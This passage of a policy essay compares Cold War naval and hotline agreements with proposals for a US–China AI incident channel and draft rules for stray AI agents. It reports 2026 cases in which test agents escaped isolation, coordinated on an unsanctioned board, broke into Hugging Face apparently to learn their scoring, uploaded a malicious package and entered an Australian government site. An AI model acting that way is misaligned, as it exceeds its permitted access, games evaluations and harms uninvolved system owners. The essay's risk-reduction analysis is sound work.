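Even the topics in the safe column carry some risk. Training models on human ratings of their answers came out of safety research and also made chatbots much better products. Research on safety and research on performance therefore overlap, though Shoker and colleagues treat them as separate. The Center for American Progress argues that both countries should publish their research on alignment and control anyway, because a rival's uncontrolled model could endanger everyone. That seems right for work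 that mainly makes models easier to control.

The history of the Cox Report suggests some precautions. Before each meeting, both governments could confirm in writing that it was lawful, and the participants could keep a bilingual list of everything they exchanged. Each government could also assess once a year what it had gained and what it might have given away. Officials could then use these records to answer any later allegation that the meetings had been a channel for spying. They should approve the agenda as a whole and then leave the scientists alone to discuss it, since Hecker found the supervision of the 1990s stifling.

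### What company scientists can tell a foreign government

The 1994 exchanges are a good test of how much scientists can reveal about their government's intentions. That March, Du Xiangwan told Hecker that China would sign the test ban, but only after a few more tests. It signed in 1996, after finishing them. In October 1994, during the week Hecker's group visited CAEP, the academy carried out a nuclear test without his knowledge. His hosts had said they needed more tests to improve safety. According to a 2025 history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, that week's test was a step toward advanced warheads that would let China put several on one missile. The Chinese scientists had correctly told Hecker what their government would do, but had given him only part of the reason.

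Those scientists worked at the center of a state weapons program, whereas an engineer at Anthropic or DeepSeek might know nothing about a secret project at a military site. In the earlier example, an unexplained cluster of chips raised an analyst's estimate of a crash program to 31%. Suppose a scientist from the rival's best-known lab then says there is no such program. If 95% of scientists would say this when it was true, and 80% would say it when it was false because they did not know about the program or could not admit it, the analyst's estimate should fall only to 27%.

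Company scientists are more convincing when they discuss their own work. A Chinese expert who had struggled to build reliable safeguards could tell Beijing that Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos made technical sense. An American who knew the engineers at a Chinese lab might recognize an accident that an intelligence analyst would mistake for an attack. They could correct the smaller errors that make a crash program seem likely, though they could not rule one out.

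The scientists' conclusions also have to reach people in power. Hecker briefed every American administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on his visits to North Korea and found that he had little effect on policy. Scientists returning from a meeting should therefore brief the analysts who follow the rival's AI program, as well as an adviser who sees the president regularly.

Regular meetings would also let each side learn who normally attends. If several researchers suddenly stopped coming, analysts might suspect that they had moved to secret work, as Flyorov did in 1942 after American physicists stopped publishing. Travel restrictions make this clue unreliable because they keep researchers at home regardless of what they are working on. Letting absent researchers join by video would at least show that they were still free to talk to foreigners.

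## The Incidents at Sea agreement and rules for encounters between AI systems

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 mostly set rules for how American and Soviet crews should behave when their ships and aircraft met, whereas notices, satellite images, inspections and scientific meetings all give a rival information. Similar rules might be useful for AI, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents from American companies broke into outside computer systems during tests, and a foreign government could easily mistake such a break-in for an attack. But warships fly flags and their captains learn the same rules of navigation, while an AI agent can reach a system unannounced from a rented computer in a third country.

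### What the two navies agreed

In the 1960s Soviet and American crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and practiced attack runs. According to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the aircraft carrier Essex on 25 May 1968, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea with no survivors. The United States had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Smith, in *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, writes that naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the agreement. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

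*Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) suggests that fear of escalation probably did most to change the Soviet position. More than 200 Soviet ships had taken part in an exercise called Okean in 1970, and they were so close together that one collision could have drawn in other ships. A Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders worried about young captains who lacked the skill or maturity to handle such encounters far from home. By then Soviet crews were also watching American forces around the world, so they had as much to lose from harassment as the Americans did.

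*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) gives the agreement's main provisions. Ships had to stay well clear of each other. Crews could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects toward them or light up their bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over them. Ships could still spy on each other without "embarrassing or endangering" the ship they were watching.

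Captains had to use the international code to signal what they were doing. During the first year the two navies added their own signals, including one for a ship doing oceanographic work. Each government had to give three to five days' notice of anything it planned at sea that might endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, each navy sent its information through the other's naval attaché, and delegations from both navies met every year to review complaints.

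A committee considered setting minimum distances, but the protocol that followed in 1973 set none. It only extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships. Captains still had to judge for themselves what "well clear" meant, which they could do because they had similar training.

### Incident counts and better evidence

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He took the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and it is unclear what they include. David Winkler's history lists about 250 encounters from 1945 to 1972, or about nine a year, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*. The two counts probably cover very different things.

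A drop over two years would not prove much about the agreement's effect. Redden and Saunders report that incidents also became much rarer from late 1968 through 1969, when there was no agreement, and then increased again in 1970. Incident counts also depend on reporting, which can be incomplete. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) told commanders that they were underreporting incidents with Russia. If crews are asked to report violations under an agreement, the count could rise even as behavior improves.

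The stronger evidence comes from cases in which a complaint changed what crews did. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Airlines flight 007 in September 1983, the Soviet navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement, and the harassment stopped, according to the American admiral in charge (quoted in Naval Historical Foundation, *Trust Began with a Lie*, 2016). Better relations cannot explain the change, because this was one of the most hostile months of the Cold War. The same year, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that Soviet practices had stopped after his officers raised them at yearly reviews, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

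The agreement did not end deliberate collisions. In February 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships that were passing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The two governments disagreed about the right to sail there, and rules of seamanship could not settle that dispute.

In his 1985 article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones argued that both navies wanted safer encounters and that the lack of publicity helped them deal with complaints. Winkler argues in *Incidents at Sea* that officers who shared a bond as seamen could put ideology aside and speak frankly. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute supports both explanations. According to the article, the US Navy had a special stamp for papers that only the two countries could see, and at one review in the 1980s a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised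 to punish him.

The reviews also continued when other contacts stopped. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet crews of six violations in eight days around the Harlan County, an American ship observing an exercise. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the US delegation went to Moscow. Its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (Copp, 2016) reports that the two sides also met in 2016, when the US Navy had no other regular contact with Russia.

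The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in the way that suited its own strategy, and that the agreement only changed the form of the confrontation. He is largely right, but the change was worthwhile if it meant fewer collisions between nuclear-armed navies.

### The 1998 and 2014 agreements with China

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, which some people now suggest as a model for a US–China dialogue on AI. Like the 1972 agreement, it provided for yearly meetings, but it had no detailed rules or signals. American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War. Redden and Saunders say the Americans wanted to use the meetings to work out how crews should avoid each other, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military questions.

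In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the Impeccable, an American surveillance ship, and two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the cable it was towing. Pedrozo points out that an agreement between navies would not have covered the cargo ships. An AI agreement that bound only armed forces would have the same gap, since private companies run most AI agents.

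In 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a more detailed code of signals for unplanned encounters. The two countries' defense ministries also signed one memorandum on giving notice of major military activities and another on behavior at sea and in the air. The second repeated the 1972 ban on aiming weapons, and in 2015 the ministries added rules for encounters between aircraft. Only a year later, American officials credited these agreements with preventing a repeat of the worst incidents of 2013 and 2014, according to Marine Link. By 2023, however, dangerous maneuvers at sea and close passes by Chinese fighters were in the news again.

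The written rules were good enough by then, but China and the United States disagree about whether American ships and planes should be near China at all. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity within 200 nautical miles of its coast, while the United States regards most of that area as open to everyone. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had wanted the same freedom at sea as the United States. The Naval Institute article gives two more reasons. Each side now publicizes the other's misbehavior, so a Chinese admiral is very unlikely to admit to bad flying. The agreements are also between defense ministries, so the Chinese leadership can order its ministry to break off contact, as it has done several times, usually over Taiwan.

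### Seat belts and speeding

American officials have often cited a Chinese objection that such rules are like a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. If American crews felt safer near China's coast, they might go there more often and come closer.

Redden and Saunders argue that China harasses American ships and planes because the risk of an accident may persuade Washington to send fewer of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of tactic a "threat that leaves something to chance". Rules that remove the danger would also remove this pressure on Washington. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but more about national security.

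Not everyone in the Chinese military agrees. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel, called for US–China confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as his example, according to CNAS. He was writing as an individual, and Beijing did not adopt his proposal. But the seat-belt objection depends on other countries' forces approaching China, rather than the reverse. China's navy now operates much farther from home than it did in 2012, and as it watches other countries' forces near their own coasts more often, it will want more protection for its crews.

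### The proposed International Autonomous Incidents Agreement

The 1972 rules assume that each vessel has a crew. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, and the drone crashed. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that the Russian pilot would have violated the 1972 agreement if the aircraft had carried people. It also finds that the 2014 US–China memorandum apparently excludes uncrewed warships. The memorandum has a rule against shining lasers at people, for instance, but does not mention blinding a drone's sensors.

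In January 2021 CNAS proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that advised Congress, took up the idea the same year. Militaries would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult after incidents. They might also mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals and keep them out of certain places.

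CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) sorts possible rules for encounters between AI systems by what a rival could check. One benefit of such rules, according to CNAS, is that they govern behavior, which a rival can observe from outside, unlike code.

| Rule for uncrewed ships and aircraft | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|
| Follow the usual rules for avoiding collisions | Yes, by watching how they move |
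| Carry agreed lights or markings and broadcast an identity | Yes |
| Stay out of an agreed area | Yes for those it detects, but small ones are easy to miss |
| Declare whether a machine or a remote pilot is in control | Not readily |
| Fire only if fired upon | Not readily, until it happens |
| Carry no nuclear weapons | Not readily |

The fourth row is a problem for the 2021 plan to mark systems by their level of autonomy. Rivals would have little reason to trust such a mark, because a government could paint "autonomous" on a remotely piloted drone and later blame the software for a deliberate attack.

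The 2024 paper also proposes that militaries tell each other when they lose control of an uncrewed system. Without this warning, a rival that saw a drone behaving strangely would have to guess why, and could make a serious mistake. The paper tests its ideas in a simulated crisis and concludes that governments might set the rules aside in a real one, partly because destroying a drone is a less dangerous way to show resolve than killing a crew. Under its proposal, either country could also suspend most of the rules at any time. This would make the agreement easier to sign, but a sudden suspension could itself look like preparation for an attack.

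### What counts as an encounter between AI programs

Two training runs never meet. The AI agents that companies build can, however, end up in other people's computers.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation scored them. In September Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.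 Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to conceal what they did.

If the OpenAI agents had attacked a Chinese cloud company, its security staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders from American-controlled machines. The staff would have had no reason to suspect that the intruders were after a test score.

An encounter could therefore mean any case where an AI system run from one country enters or disrupts a computer system in the other without permission. Uncrewed vehicles would stay under the military rules. This definition leaves out ordinary contact, such as an American shopping agent placing an order on a Chinese website.

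The closest precedent is the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1989 and which is less famous than the Incidents at Sea agreement. According to Raynova's summary, a side that detected interference with its command and control networks could inform the other, which had to end the interference quickly if it found that its own forces were the cause. The agreement also covered troops who entered the other country by mistake, a situation that has much in common with that of a stray AI agent. The troops had to take account of the host's instructions and either leave or go to a place that the host's forces chose, where they could contact their defense attaché or consular officials.

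### Five draft rules

Rules for AI encounters would have to bind the people who run the agents. Anthropic's models did not believe they were in a real system, so a rule that relied on the model to recognize a trespass would have failed. A first version could be short:

- **Identify.** The operator's network equipment attaches a signed code to everything a test agent sends out. Anyone who finds the agent can use the code to reach a duty office.
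- **Stop.** The operator halts every agent in the test, cancels the passwords they used and removes any files they left behind.
- **Notify.** The operator tells its own government, which warns the other government over an incident channel within 24 hours of discovering the intrusion.
- **Preserve records.** The operator keeps complete logs for a year and gives the victim a copy of what the agents did on its machines.
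- **Review jointly.** Engineers and officials from both countries meet in private every year to go over the cases.

The sea was a favorable setting for rules like these, and AI lacks several of its advantages.

| Rule | Attribution | Speed | Deniable intelligence work | No shared profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identify** | Solves it for agents that carry the code | Automatic | Spies will not comply | Needs a common technical standard |
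| **Stop** | The victim must first find the operator | Needs automatic cutoffs | Agencies will want an exemption | Simple enough without one |
| **Notify** | Useful if it comes before a complaint | Too slow to prevent damage, but perhaps in time to prevent retaliation | A spy who is caught can claim an accident | Labs must agree on what is worth reporting |
| **Preserve records** | The best evidence after the fact | Automatic | Logs can reveal methods | Formats differ from lab to lab |
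| **Review jointly** | Can settle disputed cases | Far too slow for a crisis | Both sides will stay silent about some cases | Could slowly create one |

**Attribution** is harder than at sea because the company that made a model, the person using it and the computer running it may be in three different countries. For example, the Chinese hacking case that Anthropic reported in 2025 involved an American model. The code therefore has to name the operator. A valid signature would be good evidence of who sent an agent, but a missing one would mean little because criminals would not use the code.

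AI agents act too fast for some of the practices that worked for ships. American naval commanders have 15 days to report a violation by a Russian ship. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 360 actions in an hour, and 700 such agents would take about 250,000. People cannot supervise that many, so the equipment would have to cut off any test agent that reached an address outside the test. The notice only needs to arrive before the victim's government decides how to respond.

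Deniable intelligence work is the most serious difficulty, because both governments deliberately break into each other's networks and neither will sign rules that forbid it. The 1972 agreement handled a similar problem by regulating how ships watched each other instead of banning surveillance. Rules for stray AI agents could leave out espionage, but a spy service might then pass off a deliberate intrusion as a stray agent.

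A notice that an AI agent has strayed is stronger evidence of an accident if it arrives before the other side complains. Suppose Chinese investigators find an American agent in a power company's network and think it equally likely to be a stray or a deliberate operation. Suppose also that American labs would report 80% of their strays before China complained, while an intelligence agency would report only 5% of its operations, because reporting an operation would ruin it. An early notice then lowers the chance of a deliberate operation from 50% to 6%. If no notice comes before the complaint, the chance rises to 83%. If 95% of innocent labs and 70% of intelligence agencies would then claim an accident, such a claim lowers the chance only to 78%.

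These numbers are invented, but they show why early notice of an intrusion could be more convincing than notice of a training run, because a spy who sent it would give up the operation. They also show that a careless lab can look guilty when it stays silent only because its staff have not noticed that an agent escaped.

The lack of a shared profession would matter most in the yearly review. American and Soviet officers could look at the same photograph and agree that a captain had come too close, because seamen had shared rules and customs for centuries. AI engineers have no agreed standard for how well a lab should isolate a test. The closest equivalent to a shared profession is the network of computer emergency response teams, whose staff already exchange technical warnings across borders. They would be better founding members of a review than diplomats, though many Chinese and American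 specialists in this field also have ties to intelligence agencies.

China might raise the seat-belt objection again, that a lab has less reason to prevent break-ins if it can excuse each one with a prompt notice. Limiting the excuses would help. For example, if the same lab caused a second intrusion within a year, the rules could require its government to explain at the review what the lab had changed.

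Washington could act before Beijing agreed to all of this. CNAS suggests that the United States could declare its own rules for uncrewed systems first. American labs could likewise adopt the first four rules for their test agents. Chinese security staff who found a signed agent would benefit from the code whether or not their government had agreed to it.

### Mistakes the rules could prevent

The rules would be most useful for keeping a government from mistaking an escaped test agent for a state attack. They could also help when an agent maps a data center's network without damaging it. A government that feared sabotage of its AI program might see the mapping as preparation for a strike, especially if its rival had threatened such strikes as a deterrent. The equivalent mistake with uncrewed ships and aircraft is to think the other side's leaders ordered what was actually a malfunction.

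Incident reports would reveal very little about whether a rival was ahead. A report might show a rival that a lab's agents could break into a well-defended system. But the number of incidents depends on how carefully a lab isolates its tests as well as on how capable its models are, so a weaker lab could have several incidents while a lab with the best model and excellent security had none. A crash program working on a closed network would cause no encounters, so a rival could not treat a year without incidents as reassurance.

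## Cold War hotlines and the US–China channel for AI incidents

A lab that finds one of its test agents inside a foreign computer system needs a quick way to warn the other government before officials there conclude that they are under attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warnings about serious AI accidents or misbehavior. They have said little publicly about how it will work. As announced, it lets each government report trouble with its own models, but it doesn't explicitly give either one the right to ask about a program that looks suspicious. American and Soviet officials faced similar choices and eventually set up one line for leaders in a crisis and another for routine notices.

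### The 1963 link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours. American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy relied on a telegraph messenger, and Ruhl quotes Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled praying that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw the missiles, partly because radio was faster.

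The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on a direct link in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. The link used teleprinters, machines that print typed messages, rather than the red telephone usually shown in films. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and the receiving side translated each message. Written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of interpreters making mistakes.

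Operators tested the link every hour. The Americans sent passages from authors such as Shakespeare, and the Soviets replied with Chekhov. Because of these tests, a leader who got no answer could be fairly sure the equipment was working.

The two governments first made serious use of the link on 5 June 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson on the morning Israel attacked Egypt. The two men exchanged about 20 messages during the Six-Day War. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and the US Navy sent aircraft toward it from a carrier. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet and might have thought the planes were joining the war. Johnson used the link to tell Kosygin where the planes were going and why, which is the kind of explanation a confidence-building measure should provide.

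A hotline can also deliver threats quickly. Two days later, Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria, and Johnson ordered the fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

Ruhl admits that it is hard to assess how well hotlines work, because most of the messages are classified and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. The Liberty message is good evidence for the narrow claim about CBMs, since it explained a particular flight to the Soviet Union, but it does not prove that the Soviets would otherwise have responded with force.

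### The 1971 accidents agreement and the 1987 centers

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate one of their nuclear weapons and create a risk of war. They also agreed to give warning if their missile detection systems picked up unidentified objects, or if something interfered with those systems, and the event could create the same risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could volunteer or request information. Urgent messages would go mainly over the 1963 hotline, to which a separate agreement signed the same day added satellite circuits.

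The agreement covered a government's own accidents, unusual things it had detected, and questions for its rival. Of these, public descriptions of the 2026 AI channel clearly include only the accidents.

By the 1980s, arms control was producing a growing number of routine messages that presidents didn't need to read. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner campaigned for joint centers that would also help manage crises. In September 1987, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers with a narrower role, in which duty officers in each capital would exchange notices in fixed formats around the clock. Leaders would keep their own link for emergencies. Under New START alone, the American and Russian centers exchanged more than 25,000 notices.

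| | Leaders' link (1963) | Notice centers (1987) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sends messages** | Heads of government, with their advisers | Duty officers |
| **How often** | Rarely, apart from tests | Many times a week |
| **Typical message** | An explanation, a threat or an offer | Date and place of a missile launch |
| **Main weakness** | The leader may be slow to reply, or bluffing | The notice may not reach the people who need it |
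| **Similar message about AI** | "We believe your AI agents are shutting down our power grid" | "A company's test agent entered this server at 14:10" |

In 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed that either government could also use the centers to ask about a serious cyber incident that seemed to come from the other's territory. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the presidential election. Russia admitted nothing, so the message settled very little, but the Russian government could not later deny having received a complaint. Of the channels descended from the Cold War, this one is closest to an AI incident channel because it dealt with software and allowed questions.

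### American calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and a defense telephone link since 2008. Both have a poor record, mainly because Chinese officials have tended to avoid calls in the first hours or days of a crisis.

After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call for a week. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach senior officials in Beijing, and about 12 hours passed before a Chinese diplomat met him. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese defense ministry declined,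 and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

The reasons for these refusals were probably mainly political. A Chinese official who speaks before the leadership has settled on a position takes a considerable personal risk, and Beijing may also want to show its anger by keeping Washington waiting. Better equipment would not change either motive, but a rule that let a junior officer confirm receipt of a message without commenting on it might reduce the personal risk.

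The best-known success came in October 2020. American officials learned from intelligence that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, reportedly on the 2008 line. According to Ruhl's article, he promised that if the United States were going to attack, "I'm going to call you ahead of time."

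A general who was planning a surprise attack might have made the same promise, so the words alone were weak evidence of his intentions. They may still have helped, because Milley was answering a specific fear and the two men had known each other for years. But Chinese commanders apparently did not ask about the attack they feared. Washington learned of their fear through spying, which it could not have counted on. When the call became public in 2021, some politicians accused Milley of treason, although he told Congress that other defense officials had known about it. Anyone who staffs an AI channel will need written authority to reassure a rival.

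### The official record, May to September 2026

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The current effort dates from the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, where new channels for dialogue were announced. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, describes the promise of these channels as uncertain.

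The first specific proposal for a warning system followed on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent suggested each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as communication, well short of a treaty. The Chinese officials did not say publicly whether they accepted.

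Bessent told CNBC soon afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, according to the Hong Kong news report *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* from now財經. He wanted them to work toward a shared view of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. Senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry described the Manhattan meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A channel within the trade talks may survive the next time Beijing suspends military contacts, but it would be more exposed to tariff disputes, and trade officials have less authority over military AI.

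The governments published their agreement on 25 and 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. The Chinese version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two sides would establish a China–US AI Dialogue, hold the next exchange in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, their militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

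The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version, which differs only in two details. The next exchange would take place "by" November, and the channel would cover "SI incidents", where SI means super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. American officials seem to use the terms interchangeably. Negotiators should still define "SI", because a lawyer could argue that an ordinary coding agent that accessed a Chinese server by mistake was not superintelligent, so the incident did not have to be reported.

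### November 2026 and the missing details

Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command. They would also create a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This is about as close as an official has come to describing a confidence-building measure for AI.

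Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither report mentions progress on the incident channel or a separate round of the AI dialogue.

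It is therefore unclear whether the promised November round took place. Neither government's public account of the summit gives a date, participants or a result for such a meeting. The leaders did discuss AI in November, which an official could call an exchange, and experts from the two sides may have met quietly, but observers should not assume that the channel is working.

| | Public position by early December 2026 |
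|---|---|
| **Agreement to create a channel** | Confirmed by both governments |
| **Purpose** | Prompt alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to Bessent |
| **Who staffs it** | Not announced |
| **What counts as serious** | Not announced; the American proposal spoke of national security events |
| **What the recipient does next** | Not announced |
| **November round** | Planned; not confirmed |

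EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out most of these omissions two days before the summit. It also summarizes Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for sending a warning, and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack. He is right that the criteria matter more than the line itself. The two governments can already reach each other through embassies and existing telephones, but they have not agreed on which lab accidents warrant a prompt call.

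Some details may be secret for good reasons, since publishing the duty office's address would invite hoaxes. But companies have to know what to report and by when, so at least the threshold and the deadline should be public.

### A hotline, a standing dialogue or a red phone

Ruhl's 2024 proposal covers civilian and military AI, and he would accept an explicit agreement to discuss AI on existing hotlines. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. In another, China learns that a model built in a third country has begun accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and the US and China have minutes to respond together. A channel limited to the two countries' own models would cover the drone but not the third country's model.

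In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue between the American and Chinese governments. The two governments would develop shared definitions, exchange information regularly, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defense channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

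The proposed US–China channel for AI incidents is modeled on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which shows that Washington and Beijing can keep a narrow set of meetings going for years. The agreement's lack of detailed rules is a flaw to avoid, so the AI channel would need written procedures early on, even if officials had to leave the harder definitions for later.

The Center for American Progress has called for a "red phone" for AI. The phrase is easy to explain to a president, and a direct line between leaders would be valuable if an AI system were damaging both countries' banks and they had to decide within minutes whether to disconnect the banks. It would be much less useful for reporting that an AI agent had read a few files in a provincial hospital. If officials have only a red phone, they are likely to keep quiet about small accidents and make their first call about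 a catastrophe.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the United States and China need a habit of talking. Discussing small accidents is the best way to form one. A sensible arrangement would combine a duty office for frequent technical messages, yearly reviews like those Godek and Elmgren suggest, and a rule for passing the rare emergency to the existing line between the two countries' leaders.

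### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, *Information Age* reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

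The delay was about nine to 17 weeks, depending on the exact days. Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If Chinese investigators had found the same model in one of their health ministry's systems in July, they would have had most of the summer to develop their own explanation, and an American apology in September would have looked like a response to getting caught.

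Such a delay can build up if a company is slow to notice that an agent has strayed, slow to tell its own government, or slow to let that government tell the victim's government. A hotline between two capitals shortens only the last of these delays, so most of the work has to happen inside the companies and in domestic law.

Existing reporting deadlines vary widely. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A break-in that hurt nobody might not count as critical. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give many network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. An American company that used its full 15 days could still be preparing its report two weeks after Chinese officials had found the intruder and told their superiors.

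### Who answers, and when

The State Department office that exchanges missile notices with Russia is the natural place for the American end of the channel. It already operates around the clock and is used to translating short technical messages, though it would need a few AI engineers on call. The Treasury is leading the talks, but it would be an odd choice to receive an overnight warning about a runaway agent. China's national computer emergency response team has the right technical staff, and it would need a liaison officer from the Foreign Ministry who could reach senior leaders. Each office should have a named deputy for every shift.

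The trigger should be something a company engineer can recognize. "National security event" is too hard to recognize because an engineer cannot know how a foreign government will classify an accident. A better rule would cover any AI agent's intrusion into the other country's computers, as in the draft rules for encounters, and any time a developer loses control of a frontier model that could reach the other country. The offices would then decide how urgently to act based on where the agent went and whether it is still running.

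| | Notice | Alert | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What has happened** | An agent entered an ordinary system, and the operator has stopped it | The agent is still running, or it entered a government network, a hospital, a utility or an AI lab | People could die, or the victim could reasonably take it for an attack by a state |
| **First message, counted from discovery** | 24 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
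| **An officer confirms receipt** | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| **Technical reply** | 3 days | 24 hours | As soon as possible, with updates every hour |
| **Who hears about it** | Duty offices | Duty offices and national security staff | Leaders, on their own line as well |

The company should phone its national office as soon as it has good reason to believe that one of these things has happened, even if it does not know why. The office would have authority to send the first message without waiting for the company's lawyers or a meeting of senior officials, because the deadlines in the table leave no time for either.

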